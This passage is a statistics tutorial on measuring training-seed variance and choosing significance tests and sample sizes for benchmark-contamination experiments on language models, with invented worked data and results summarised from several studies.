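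Kirouane and Petrocheilos found training variation about twice as large as item-sampling error. Scores from their three Greek runs had a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4, while item-sampling error was ±3.4 points for 1,000 items. Decoding was greedy, so the spread came from training, where the seed set the order of the data and the starting values of the small weight matrices added to the model. Nearly all of the spread came from one run that scored far below the other two. That model left out the requested final answer line on 41 percent of the items, against 10 and 3 percent for the others, so part of its lower score came from formatting. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the reported 95 percent interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The study is better evidence that a run can go badly wrong than that 4.4 points is a typical standard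 deviation.

At the other extreme, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three training runs. Each run started from the same 1.6-billion-parameter model, which had completed 90 percent of its training, and finished the training on different data. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 points over ten tasks.

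The design makes this figure small in two ways. First, the three models shared their initial weights and nine tenths of their training, so the figure leaves out any differences that would have arisen before the split. Second, the 0.1 describes an average over ten tasks. Standard deviations on single tasks ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points, and if the tasks varied independently, averaging alone would reduce the figure to about 0.16. Gao and colleagues reasonably offer it as a reference point for their own ten-task averages. A laboratory that used it for a single benchmark, or for runs trained from scratch, would badly underestimate its error.

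How early researchers vary a random choice seems to matter more than which choice they vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares five small models with different initial weights, five with different data orders, and five with both. The standard deviation of the loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was 0.0076 for different weights, 0.0072 for different data orders, and 0.0082 for both, so changing either one alone gave nearly the full spread. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes something similar for benchmark accuracy. With eight seeds and 1.3-billion-parameter models, accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

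Seed variation also depends on the benchmark. The table above lists MMLU in two formats, with the same models and questions, and the seed variation is more than twice as large when the model has to choose a letter, a format in which these models scored close to chance. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compares single items across eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model and finds HellaSwag among the noisiest benchmarks. Its wrong answers are almost as probable as the right ones, so a small change in the model can flip the choice. HellaSwag's total score is still one of the steadiest in the table, presumably because flips in both directions cancel over 10,000 items. Accuracy matters too, since a right-or-wrong score can vary most when the model gets an item right about half the time.

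Researchers also compute the figure in different ways. Heineman and colleagues average each run's scores over its last few saved versions before comparing seeds. This removes the movement between versions, so the figure is smaller than it would be if they compared only final versions. The same procedure can also give different results for different models. In Opoku and Banahene's four-mixture experiment, the advantage on the original wording had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across the clean runs of the small Qwen model and 1.6 across those of SmolLM2. The effect of the exact leak was therefore significant only in SmolLM2, although the estimate there was smaller.

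Some published "seed variance" comes from rerunning one finished model without retraining it. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) ran one model three times on a benchmark of images and video from fixed cameras. With greedy decoding, the standard deviations on five tasks were between 0.09 and 0.42 points. On a task with 163 items, the standard deviation was 0.31, while the 95 percent margin for item sampling was ±7.64. They conclude that item sampling is the dominant source of uncertainty and warn against using their seed figures to judge whether two models differ.

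This is compatible with the Greek study because the two concern different comparisons. Bhat and colleagues rank finished models that nobody will retrain, so they need the item error and can ignore the training seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare training recipes, each of which can produce many models. A contamination study also compares recipes, one with the leak and one without, so a figure like 0.31 can't be used to estimate the run variance in its formula.

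### Four models, four seeds each

Opoku and Banahene measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 leaked GSM8K questions, kept another 100 questions unleaked, and trained each model with four seeds. All 16 runs used the same leaked questions. The table gives each model's mean difference in differences over its four runs, in points, and the range across those runs.

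| Model | Leaked wording | Range | Unseen paraphrases | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 8 | 15.4 | 16 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 8 | 36.1 | 12 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 9 | 21.3 | 15 |
| All four | 25.2 | | 19.2 | |

As proportions, the pooled effects are +0.252 on the leaked wording (95% interval 0.180 to 0.325) and +0.192 on paraphrases the models never saw (95% interval 0.125 to 0.260). The intervals come from a two-level bootstrap. Like the method in *The MultiBERTs* (2021), this resampling method treats seeds and test items as separate sources of uncertainty.

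SmolLM2's result on paraphrases shows why both are necessary. Its four runs gave 4.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 points. An interval based only on these numbers would run from about 3.4 to 4.6 and would suggest a small effect known very precisely. The two-level interval runs from −4.3 to 12.3. The narrow interval applies only to retraining the model on the same 100 leaked questions and comparing them with the same 100 unleaked ones. With a different random split, the effect could easily disappear.

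For the larger effects too, item sampling adds more uncertainty than run-to-run variation. Qwen's four runs on the leaked wording gave 24, 21, 23 and 29 points, so the standard error from run-to-run variation is only 1.7 points. The interval from the original single run, which accounted only for item sampling, was 8 to 40 points. With four runs it was 9.9 to 38.7. If seeds had been the main source of uncertainty, quadrupling the runs would have made the interval about half as wide.

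Opoku and Banahene most wanted to know what share of the gain carries over to paraphrases, which they estimated at 0.192/0.252, or 76 percent. Before they added seeds, resampling the questions gave an interval from 54 to 108 percent. Afterward the interval ran from 50 to 113 percent. Three more seeds per model did not narrow it because every run used the same 200 questions, so the sampling error from the questions did not change. The interval widened slightly because the new one included run-to-run variation and the earlier one did not. Halving the sampling error from the questions would take about four times as many, 400 leaked and 400 unleaked, and GSM8K's test set is large enough to supply them.

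## Computing the test from a handful of runs

Most laboratories can afford only a few training runs per condition, and with so few runs the choice of test can decide whether a result counts as significant. Suppose a laboratory trains five pairs of models. The two models in a pair share a seed and everything else except the leak. Their scores, which are invented, are these:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
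|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61.3 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 61.12 | 0.71 |
| Contaminated | 62.1 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.04 | 0.36 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The estimated score inflation is 0.92 points. Four common tests compare it only with variation between runs. A two-level bootstrap and a mixed-effects model also account for variation from the sampling of test items.

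### The paired t-test

A paired t-test uses only the five differences.

1. Average the differences: 4.6/5 = 0.92.
2. Subtract this mean from each difference, which gives −0.12, 0.88, −0.62, 0.68 and −0.82. The squares add up to 2.308.
3. Divide by the number of pairs minus one and take the square root: √(2.308/4) = 0.76, the standard deviation.
4. Divide by the square root of the number of pairs: 0.76/√5 = 0.34, the standard error.
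5. Divide the mean by the standard error: t = 0.92/0.34 = 2.71.
6. Look up this value in the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom: p = 0.054.

The degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus one, and they measure how much information is available to estimate the standard deviation. Five differences give only a rough estimate, so large values of t arise by chance more often than under a normal distribution, which would have given p = 0.007 for the same t of 2.71. With 4 degrees of freedom, the 95 percent interval extends 2.776 standard errors on each side of the mean, from −0.02 to 1.86 points.

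The test assumes that the pairs are independent and that the differences follow a bell curve, though the scores themselves don't have to. Five differences are too few to check the bell-curve assumption.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's test treats the scores as two unpaired groups whose variances (squared standard deviations) may differ. The variances are 0.507 for the control models and 0.128 for the contaminated ones. Dividing each by five gives 0.1014 and 0.0256, the squared standard errors of the two means. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1014 + 0.0256) = 0.356, and t = 0.92/0.356 = 2.58.

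The degrees of freedom come from a formula that gives less credit when one group supplies most of the variance:

(0.1014 + 0.0256)² / (0.1014²/4 + 0.0256²/4) = 5.9

The test gives p = 0.042 and an interval from 0.04 to 1.80 points. The older t-test, which assumes equal spreads, would use 8 degrees of freedom and give p = 0.033.

Welch's t-test is the usual choice when the runs don't share seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) recommend it in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, after comparing six tests on simulated scores and on 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. Student's and Welch's t-tests were more robust than the others when their assumptions were violated, and Welch's had slightly fewer false positives. But when one group's scores were skewed, its false-positive rate could reach about 10 percent instead of 5, even with many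 runs. For doubtful cases, the paper suggests a stricter threshold, such as 0.01.

### When sharing a seed helps

The paired test gave the larger p-value here, although pairing is supposed to make a comparison more precise. It does so when the scores in a pair are correlated, meaning that a seed that is lucky for the control model is also lucky for the contaminated one. Subtraction then removes the shared luck. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the size of the gain:

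paired standard error = unpaired standard error × √(1 − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₀/(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²))

Here *r* is the correlation between the paired scores, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ are the standard deviations of the two groups. If *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ are equal, a correlation of 0.9 makes a paired study as precise as an unpaired one with ten times as many runs. Pairing leaves the standard error unchanged if the correlation is zero and increases it if the correlation is negative.

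In the worked data, the correlation is 0.11. Pairing lowers the standard error by 5 percent, from 0.356 to 0.340. But it also lowers the degrees of freedom from 5.9 to 4, which raises the multiplier for the 95 percent interval by 13 percent, from 2.46 to 2.78, so the interval gets wider. If the correlation had been 0.9, with the same means and spreads, the paired test would have given p = 0.008.

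With only a handful of runs, pairing can widen the confidence interval. If both groups vary equally, pairing narrows the interval only when the correlation exceeds roughly 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten. Sharma writes that pairing loses no efficiency at zero correlation, which is true of the variance and nearly true of the interval with the 22 seeds used in that study.

The size of the correlation depends on what the runs in each pair share. Sharma found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy where a learning program sets taxes. The paired interval for one outcome was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one. The correlations were probably high because the simulator settles into one of a few tax regimes and the seed largely determines which one. Language-model training may have nothing comparable, so these correlations are a poor guide for a contamination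 study.

*The MultiBERTs* describes a closer case, in which 25 pretrained versions of the language model BERT were each trained further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. Each pair consisted of the same model before and after this training. A measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlap, but most models showed less bias than before, and a paired analysis gave p = 0.001. A laboratory that adds benchmark items to the fine-tuning data for several pretrained checkpoints should likewise compare each contaminated model with a control from the same checkpoint.

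Sharing only a fine-tuning seed may help much less. In their four-mixture experiment, Opoku and Banahene paired ten runs per condition by seed. If all conditions varied as much as their clean runs did, the published intervals imply a correlation between paired runs of about 0.25 in SmolLM2 and almost zero in the small Qwen model. They measured how much better each model did on the original wording than on rewordings, and this subtraction already removes some of the differences in overall ability. Raw benchmark scores could be more strongly correlated.

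Five pairs are too few to show whether paired runs are correlated. The worked data give a correlation of 0.11, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.85 to 0.91. The laboratory therefore has to use earlier experiments to choose between the paired and unpaired analyses. If the runs share seeds and there is no evidence from earlier experiments, the paired test is the safer choice because it is valid whatever the correlation. Welch's test would reject the null hypothesis too rarely if the correlation were positive and too often if it were negative.

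### The sign-flip test

If the leak has no effect, the two models in a pair differ only by chance, and either could have been the one that scored higher. Each difference is then as likely to be negative as positive. The sign-flip test uses this directly:

1. Compute the mean of the observed differences, 0.92.
2. List every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the five differences. There are 2⁵ = 32.
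3. Compute the mean difference for each assignment.
4. Count the assignments whose mean is at least as far from zero as 0.92, and divide by 32.

All five observed differences are positive, so no other assignment gives a mean as high. Only the assignment with five minus signs gives a mean equally far from zero. The two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the one-sided p-value is 1/32 = 0.031.

The test assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero without an effect, which holds if the leak changes nothing about how scores arise. The differences don't have to be normally distributed. However, once they all have the same sign, larger differences don't lower the p-value. Differences of 8, 18, 3, 16 and 1 points would also have given 0.0625.

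This also limits the confidence interval. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes how to build an interval from any test by collecting the effect sizes it does not reject. With five pairs, the two-sided sign-flip test can't reject any effect size at the 0.05 level, so its 95 percent interval is unbounded. The highest confidence level that gives a finite interval is 93.75 percent, and that interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest, 0.1 to 1.8 points.

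### The Mann-Whitney test

The Mann-Whitney test also ignores the pairing, and it uses only the order of the scores. In ascending order, with K for control and C for contaminated, the ten scores are:

K 60.1, K 60.8, K 61.3, K 61.4, C 61.5, C 61.9, K 62.0, C 62.1, C 62.3, C 62.4

The contaminated model scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairings of a contaminated model with a control model. If the leak had no effect, all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten ranks to the contaminated models would be equally likely. Four of them give 23 or more wins, so the one-sided p-value is 4/252 = 0.016 and the two-sided p-value is 8/252 = 0.032.

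The median difference across the same 25 comparisons, 0.9 points, estimates the leak's effect. The third smallest and third largest differences, 0.1 and 2.0 points, are the ends of a confidence interval with at least 95 percent coverage, provided the leak shifts all scores by the same amount.

The test assumes that the two groups of scores would have the same distribution if there were no effect, so a difference in shape or spread can also produce a small p-value. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the false positive rate exceeded 10 percent when both groups had two-peaked distributions and one was twice as spread out as the other. When one group was skewed and the other symmetric, the rate rose with more runs. In the worked data, the control scores are twice as spread out as the contaminated ones, though five runs of each are too few to show that the true spreads differ.

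The test's advantage is that an extreme score counts only as the highest or lowest, however far it is from the others. If training had gone wrong for the second control model and it had scored 50.1 instead of 60.1, the estimated inflation would have tripled to 2.92 points. But the p-value would have risen to 0.26 in the paired t-test and 0.27 in Welch's, because the failed run would have increased the standard deviation by an even larger factor than the estimate. The Mann-Whitney and sign-flip p-values would not have changed. Such failures occurred in the Greek fine-tuning runs.

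### Four p-values from ten scores

| Test | Two-sided p | One-sided p | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.054 | 0.027 | −0.02 to 1.86 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.04 to 1.80 |
| Sign-flip | 0.0625 | 0.031 | No finite interval |
| Mann-Whitney | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.1 to 2.0 |

Two of the two-sided tests are significant at 0.05 and two are not. A laboratory that ran all of them could calculate each one correctly and still publish whichever result it preferred.

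However, the published p-value would no longer be valid. Hemerik calls a p-value valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it falls at or below any threshold is no greater than that threshold. The smallest of several p-values generally fails this condition. If two tests each have a false-positive rate of 5 percent, reporting the smaller p-value raises the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, depending on how often the tests disagree.

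Before it sees the scores, the laboratory therefore has to decide which test to use, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, whether the analysis uses the pairing, and what happens to failed runs. Opoku and Banahene did most of this before their four-mixture experiment, in a locked plan that specified seed-paired differences. They reported both results for the exact leak, p = 0.010 in SmolLM2 and p = 0.14 in the small Qwen model.

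Tests can also disagree when there are many observations, if the groups are very unequal in size. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes a regulatory case about whether the telephone company Verizon repaired competitors' lines more slowly than its own. One group had 1,664 repair times and the other had 23, and both were skewed. At a significance threshold of 0.01, the t-test that assumes equal spreads gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0045, and Welch's gave 0.0300. A permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels and recomputes the difference between the means, gave 0.0171. Hesterberg considers the permutation test clearly right and notes that t-tests are sensitive to skewness unless the groups are nearly equal in size. A contamination study with many control runs and a few contaminated ones has the same weakness.

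Colas and colleagues appear to contradict this by warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per group, but their warning is only a reason to list every relabeling when there are few runs. In their simulations, the test detected a difference of half a standard deviation 30 percent of the time with two runs per group. A test that lists every relabeling could not have produced that result, because two runs per group allow six relabelings, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 0.33.

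### The smallest p-value a test can give

The lowest possible p-value of a test that counts arrangements depends only on the number of runs. For the sign-flip test with *n* pairs, the two-sided minimum is 2/2ⁿ. For the Mann-Whitney test, it is 2 divided by the number of ways to split the runs into the two groups.

| Runs per condition | Sign-flip, smallest two-sided p | Mann-Whitney, smallest two-sided p |
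|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

With three runs per condition, neither test can give a significant two-sided result, however large the inflation. The sign-flip test needs at least six pairs. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that the Mann-Whitney p-value always exceeds 0.05 when the two groups total seven or fewer observations. Eight can be enough if the split is not too uneven. For example, three contaminated and five control runs can reach a p-value of 0.036.

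Software can hide these limits by approximating the p-value. When all three scores in one condition are higher than all three in the other, the exact Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.10, but the normal approximation gives 0.0495 if the program omits the continuity correction. With so few runs, researchers should use the exact test.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot experiment with three seeds, in which the paired differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. Because all three are positive, the sign-flip test gave the smallest p-value possible with three pairs, 0.25. The paired t-test has no such minimum, but with 2 degrees of freedom its 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean, from −0.023 to 0.069. The paper concludes that this interval is too wide to establish either a benefit or the absence of one.

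The decision rule in Du (2025), *When +1% Is Not Enough*, is subject to this limit. Du trained small image and text classifiers with three paired seeds and allowed a claim of improvement only if the sign-flip p-value was below 0.05 and a bootstrap interval lay above zero. In one comparison the new recipe was 1.03 points better on average. Welch's test gave p = 0.003, and the sign-flip test gave 0.24 (the exact value is 0.25, but Du estimated it from randomly drawn signs). Three seeds could never have produced a significant result under this rule, so its refusals to declare significance are no evidence that the gains were doubtful, although Du presents them as deliberate caution. Du also expects the rule to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but the two-sided sign-flip test needs at least six to give a p-value below 0.05.

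The limit also affected the injection study by Shihab and colleagues, which compared neighboring forms of the leak, such as exact copies against paraphrases. In all three comparisons, the difference was positive for all five seeds. They used a one-sided sign test, which counts only how many differences are positive, so each comparison gave the smallest p-value possible with five seeds, 0.031. Correcting for three comparisons raised this to 0.094. With five seeds, no result could have remained significant in all three comparisons after that correction. A paired t-test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, would have given two-sided p-values of about 0.004 or less.

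The t-tests do better with very few runs because they assume a bell curve. With normally distributed scores and a true difference of two standard deviations, Colas and colleagues found these detection rates:

| Runs per condition | t-test assuming equal spreads | Welch's t-test | Mann-Whitney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 37% | 0% |
| 5 | 79% | 77% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

With three runs, the t-tests' advantage depends entirely on an assumption that three runs can't check.

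### Resampling seeds and items

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recording how much the result varies. *The MultiBERTs* introduced a two-level version, the Multi-Bootstrap, that draws both seeds and items. Applied to a contamination study with *S* pairs of runs and *n* items, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per pair and one column per item. In each cell, enter the contaminated model's result minus the control model's, which is 1, 0 or −1 for right-or-wrong scoring.
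2. Draw *S* rows at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw *n* columns at random with replacement, and use the same columns for every row.
4. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. This is one resampled estimate of the score inflation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Sort the estimates. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent are the ends of the 95 percent interval, and the share of estimates below zero serves as a one-sided p-value.

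If the runs do not share seeds, step 2 draws the contaminated and control models separately, while step 3 still uses the same items for both. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure first averages over them.

Resampling only the models or only the test items can make a result look much stronger than resampling both. *The MultiBERTs* compared two ways of training BERT on text with swapped pronouns, using 25 models per method and a bias test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the models gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132.

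The method's mathematical guarantee holds when there are many seeds and many items. A benchmark usually has enough items, but a contamination study rarely has enough seeds. In the worked data, resampling the five differences gives too narrow an interval, from 0.32 to 1.52 points, which is less than two thirds as wide as the paired t-test's. The bootstrap p-value is zero only because all five differences are positive, so no resampled average can be negative.

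Hesterberg gives two reasons why these bootstrap intervals are too narrow. First, the bootstrap effectively divides by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance, so with five observations its standard error is 0.894 times what it should be. Second, unlike the t distribution, it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. With five normally distributed observations, a nominal 95 percent interval therefore covers the true value only about 85 percent of the time, missing it 7.7 percent of the time on each side instead of 2.5 percent.

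For five observations, Hesterberg's correction moves the cutoffs outward to the lowest and highest 0.1 percent of resampled means. On the worked data, this gives an interval of 0.14 to 1.76, which still excludes zero. No choice of cutoffs could include zero, because a resampled mean can't be lower than the smallest observed difference, which is positive here.

With three seeds, the standard bootstrap interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. About 3.7 percent of resamples consist entirely of the smallest difference, which is more than the 2.5 percent cutoff, and the same holds for the largest. Three draws from a continuous distribution fall on both sides of its median only 75 percent of the time. If the differences are distributed symmetrically, their median is also their mean, so the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true mean difference with 75 percent probability.

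These errors affect only the uncertainty that comes from seeds, so they matter little when most of the uncertainty comes from item sampling, as in the four-model experiment by Opoku and Banahene. They matter a great deal when the runs vary more than the items do. Advice differs on how many seeds a bootstrap test needs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) rules out bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs, and Colas and colleagues rule them out with fewer than 50.

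*Commutator Memory* (2026) resamples three seeds but presents the intervals as descriptions of the data, not as formal 95 percent intervals. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) resamples both items and its five seeds to compare methods of shrinking a model. In three of its eight settings, the average ranking held in more than 95 percent of resamples even though the better method varied from seed to seed. The paper warns that this shows only how stable the observed average is, not that five seeds are enough.

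In *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, Kotte (2026) uses a safeguard that suits contamination studies. When testing whether a second model helps find a text-labeling model's mistakes, Kotte counted a result only if a two-level bootstrap interval and a t interval from three seeds both excluded zero. Twelve of 18 comparisons met this requirement. The t interval guards against the bootstrap understating uncertainty across seeds, and the bootstrap accounts for variation among items.

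### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the same sources of variation with one equation. For a contamination study it can take this form:

result = average + leak effect + run term + item term + (item's own response to the leak) + residual

The run term allows each trained model to be better or worse than average across all items. The item term allows some items to be easier than others, and the next term allows the leak to help some items more than others. If runs are paired by seed, the equation needs another term for each pair. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers usually apply the equation to the log odds of a correct answer, and then have to convert the estimated effect back into points.

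*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a short version in R, a statistical programming language. The data has one row per answer, and the model has separate terms for the independent session and the item. In a contamination study, the training run takes the place of the session. The program uses Satterthwaite's method to estimate the degrees of freedom from the sources of variation, so ten runs with 1,000 answers each don't count as 10,000 independent observations. The basic version assumes that the treatment affects every item equally, and the paper advises adding terms for unequal effects where the design warrants them. Without those terms, the standard error for a claim about questions in general is too small.

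Mixed models are most useful when the data are uneven, for example when some answers are missing or the study includes several doses and model sizes. They don't make up for a lack of runs. With three or four runs per condition, the program may estimate the run-to-run variation as zero and then treat the answers as nearly independent, which brings back the pseudoreplication that the run term was meant to prevent.

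### Which test to choose

| Design and claim | Test to fix in advance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Runs share seeds; claim about this benchmark's items | Paired t-test | One failed run can hide an effect; weak correlation wastes degrees of freedom |
| Runs do not share seeds; claim about this benchmark's items | Welch's t-test | Too many false positives if scores are skewed |
| Runs share seeds; at least six pairs; failed runs likely | Two-sided sign-flip test | Little power near the minimum number of pairs |
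| Runs do not share seeds; at least four per condition; failed runs likely | Exact Mann-Whitney test | Unequal shapes or spreads can cause false positives |
| Three runs per condition | Paired or Welch's t-test, with every score reported | The result depends on a bell curve that nobody can check |
| Claim about such questions in general; at least 20 seeds | Two-level bootstrap | The seed part of the interval is still slightly too narrow |
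| Claim about such questions in general; fewer seeds | Two-level bootstrap, counted only if a t interval across seeds agrees | Low power |
| Missing answers, several doses or several model sizes | Mixed-effects model with terms for runs and items | May estimate run-to-run variation as zero |

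## How many runs are needed, and when a null result means something

The t-test formulas can also be used to calculate how many runs a study needs before training starts. In the five-seed data set from the previous section, the differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.76 points. If that is the true standard deviation and the leak adds one point, a study with five pairs has only about a 60% chance of getting a significant result. Reaching the usual target of 80% takes seven pairs.

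### From the test to the number of pairs

Suppose a leak raises the score by *δ* points, and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of *σ*. With *n* pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is *σ*/√*n*. If *n* is large, the calculation has four steps:

1. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a significant positive result when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero.
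2. Over many repeated studies, the estimates form a bell curve around *δ*, and 80 percent of that curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center.
3. The study therefore has 80 percent power when *δ* equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Setting *δ* = 2.80 × *σ*/√*n* and solving for *n* gives the number of pairs:

*n* = 7.85 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the same formula with the multiplier rounded to 8. For 90 percent power, the multiplier is 10.5. Because the formula squares the ratio, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs.

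If the runs do not share seeds, each condition needs 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)² runs, where *σ* is now the standard deviation of individual scores. The laboratory that trained five models of each kind, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, would have needed about 12 of each to detect an inflation of 1.2 points with 80 percent power.

The formula gives too few pairs when *n* is small because it uses the normal cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, while a t-test with five pairs requires 2.78. The exact calculation uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how the t statistic varies when there is a real effect. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* increases *n* until the power reaches the target. Adding two pairs to the formula's result usually comes close to the exact answer.

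| Effect divided by *σ* | Pairs by the simple formula | Pairs by the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 5 |

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of how evenly speech models perform across groups of speakers, includes a table of required seeds that matches the simple unpaired formula without the correction. Several entries are 1, but one run per condition is too few for a t-test because a single run gives no estimate of the spread.

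The exact calculation applies only to the t-test. For other tests, a laboratory can simulate many studies with a known effect, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result is significant. Simulation made a large difference when Shihab and colleagues chose how many benchmark items a contamination detector should examine. Sample sizes from a formula based on the normal distribution were meant to give 80 percent power, but the detector achieved between 1 and 74 percent in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. Simulating the actual test gave larger samples, with 78.5 to 92 percent power in eight settings. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target.

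### The smallest effect of interest

*δ* should be the smallest effect of interest, which *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* defines as the smallest effect with theoretical or practical implications. For contamination, this depends on how people use the score. If a developer is choosing between two models two points apart, two points of inflation could reverse the choice, but 0.2 points could not. If the benchmark is used only to check that a model scores above 50 percent, and the model scores 70 percent, even ten points of inflation may not matter.

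Knopov and Shvai (2026) give an example of such reasoning in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. They compared a standard way of training an image model with a more complicated one, measuring how well the model separates familiar from unfamiliar images on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They set the limit at 0.01 because a smaller gain would not justify the extra complexity. They acknowledge that the limit was chosen only during the analysis of the original study's results.

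If researchers choose the limit after seeing the data, readers may suspect that they picked one to suit the results. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) advises researchers to justify the number of observations before collecting any, so that they don't learn only after a nonsignificant result that the study was too small. If the laboratory cannot do enough runs to detect the effect it cares about, it should report the smallest effect it could reliably detect. It should not call this the smallest effect of interest, which depends on what matters to the people who use the score.

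### Ten seeds and two models

The number of runs needed can vary considerably between models. In Opoku and Banahene's four-mixture experiment, with ten seeds per mixture, the exact leak raised the advantage on the original wording by 2.0 points in SmolLM2-360M (p = 0.010) and by 4.3 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B (p = 0.14), whose runs varied more.

The published intervals are enough to calculate the standard deviations. A 95 percent interval from ten pairs extends 2.262 standard errors on each side of the estimate. SmolLM2's interval extends 1.4 points on each side, so the standard error is 1.4/2.262 = 0.62 points. Multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation of 1.96 points.

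| | SmolLM2-360M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, in points | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 95% interval | 0.6 to 3.4 | −1.8 to 10.4 |
| Standard error | 0.62 | 2.70 |
| Standard deviation of paired differences | 1.96 | 8.53 |
| Pairs for a two-point effect, simple formula | 8 | 143 |
| Pairs with the small-sample correction | 10 | 145 |

Ten seeds were about enough to detect a two-point effect for SmolLM2 but far too few for Qwen. If Qwen's true effect had been two points, the experiment would have detected it only about one time in ten. With ten pairs, a study has 80 percent power only for effects of at least about one standard deviation of the paired differences, which is 8.5 points for Qwen.

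Opoku and Banahene call the Qwen result underpowered and say that the evidence for an effect comes from one of the two models. That is a fair reading, but the results do not show that the leak affected the models differently, because the two estimates differ by 2.3 points and the standard error of that difference is 2.8.

Using Qwen's observed effect of 4.3 points for *δ* can make a follow-up study too small. The corrected formula gives only 33 pairs, but the data are also compatible with a much smaller effect. If the true effect is two points, a study with 33 pairs will miss it about three times in four. The problem is worse when researchers follow up only significant results. With ten pairs and Qwen's spread, an estimate had to exceed 6.1 points to be significant, so any significant estimate of a true two-point effect would have been at least three times too large.

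Calculating power from the observed effect after the study is also uninformative, because it only restates the p-value on another scale. For Qwen, p = 0.14 becomes a power of about 30 percent. The useful calculation is the study's power to detect the smallest effect of interest, and that effect size has to come from outside the data.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formula also needs *σ*, and a laboratory that has never trained the model on the benchmark usually has to run a pilot to estimate it. An estimate from only a few runs is imprecise. Even with Qwen's ten pairs, the data are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 5.9 to 15.6 points, so detecting a two-point effect could take between 68 and 476 pairs. For the three Greek runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the upper limit for the standard deviation gives a required number of runs about 145 times as large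 as the lower limit does.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* bases its estimates of how many seeds are needed on six seeds, and says they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. For one measure of fairness across accents, the estimate is 94 seeds, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train". For another measure, the estimate fell from five seeds to one when the training data increased from 460 to 960 hours, so an estimate from one training setup may not apply to another.

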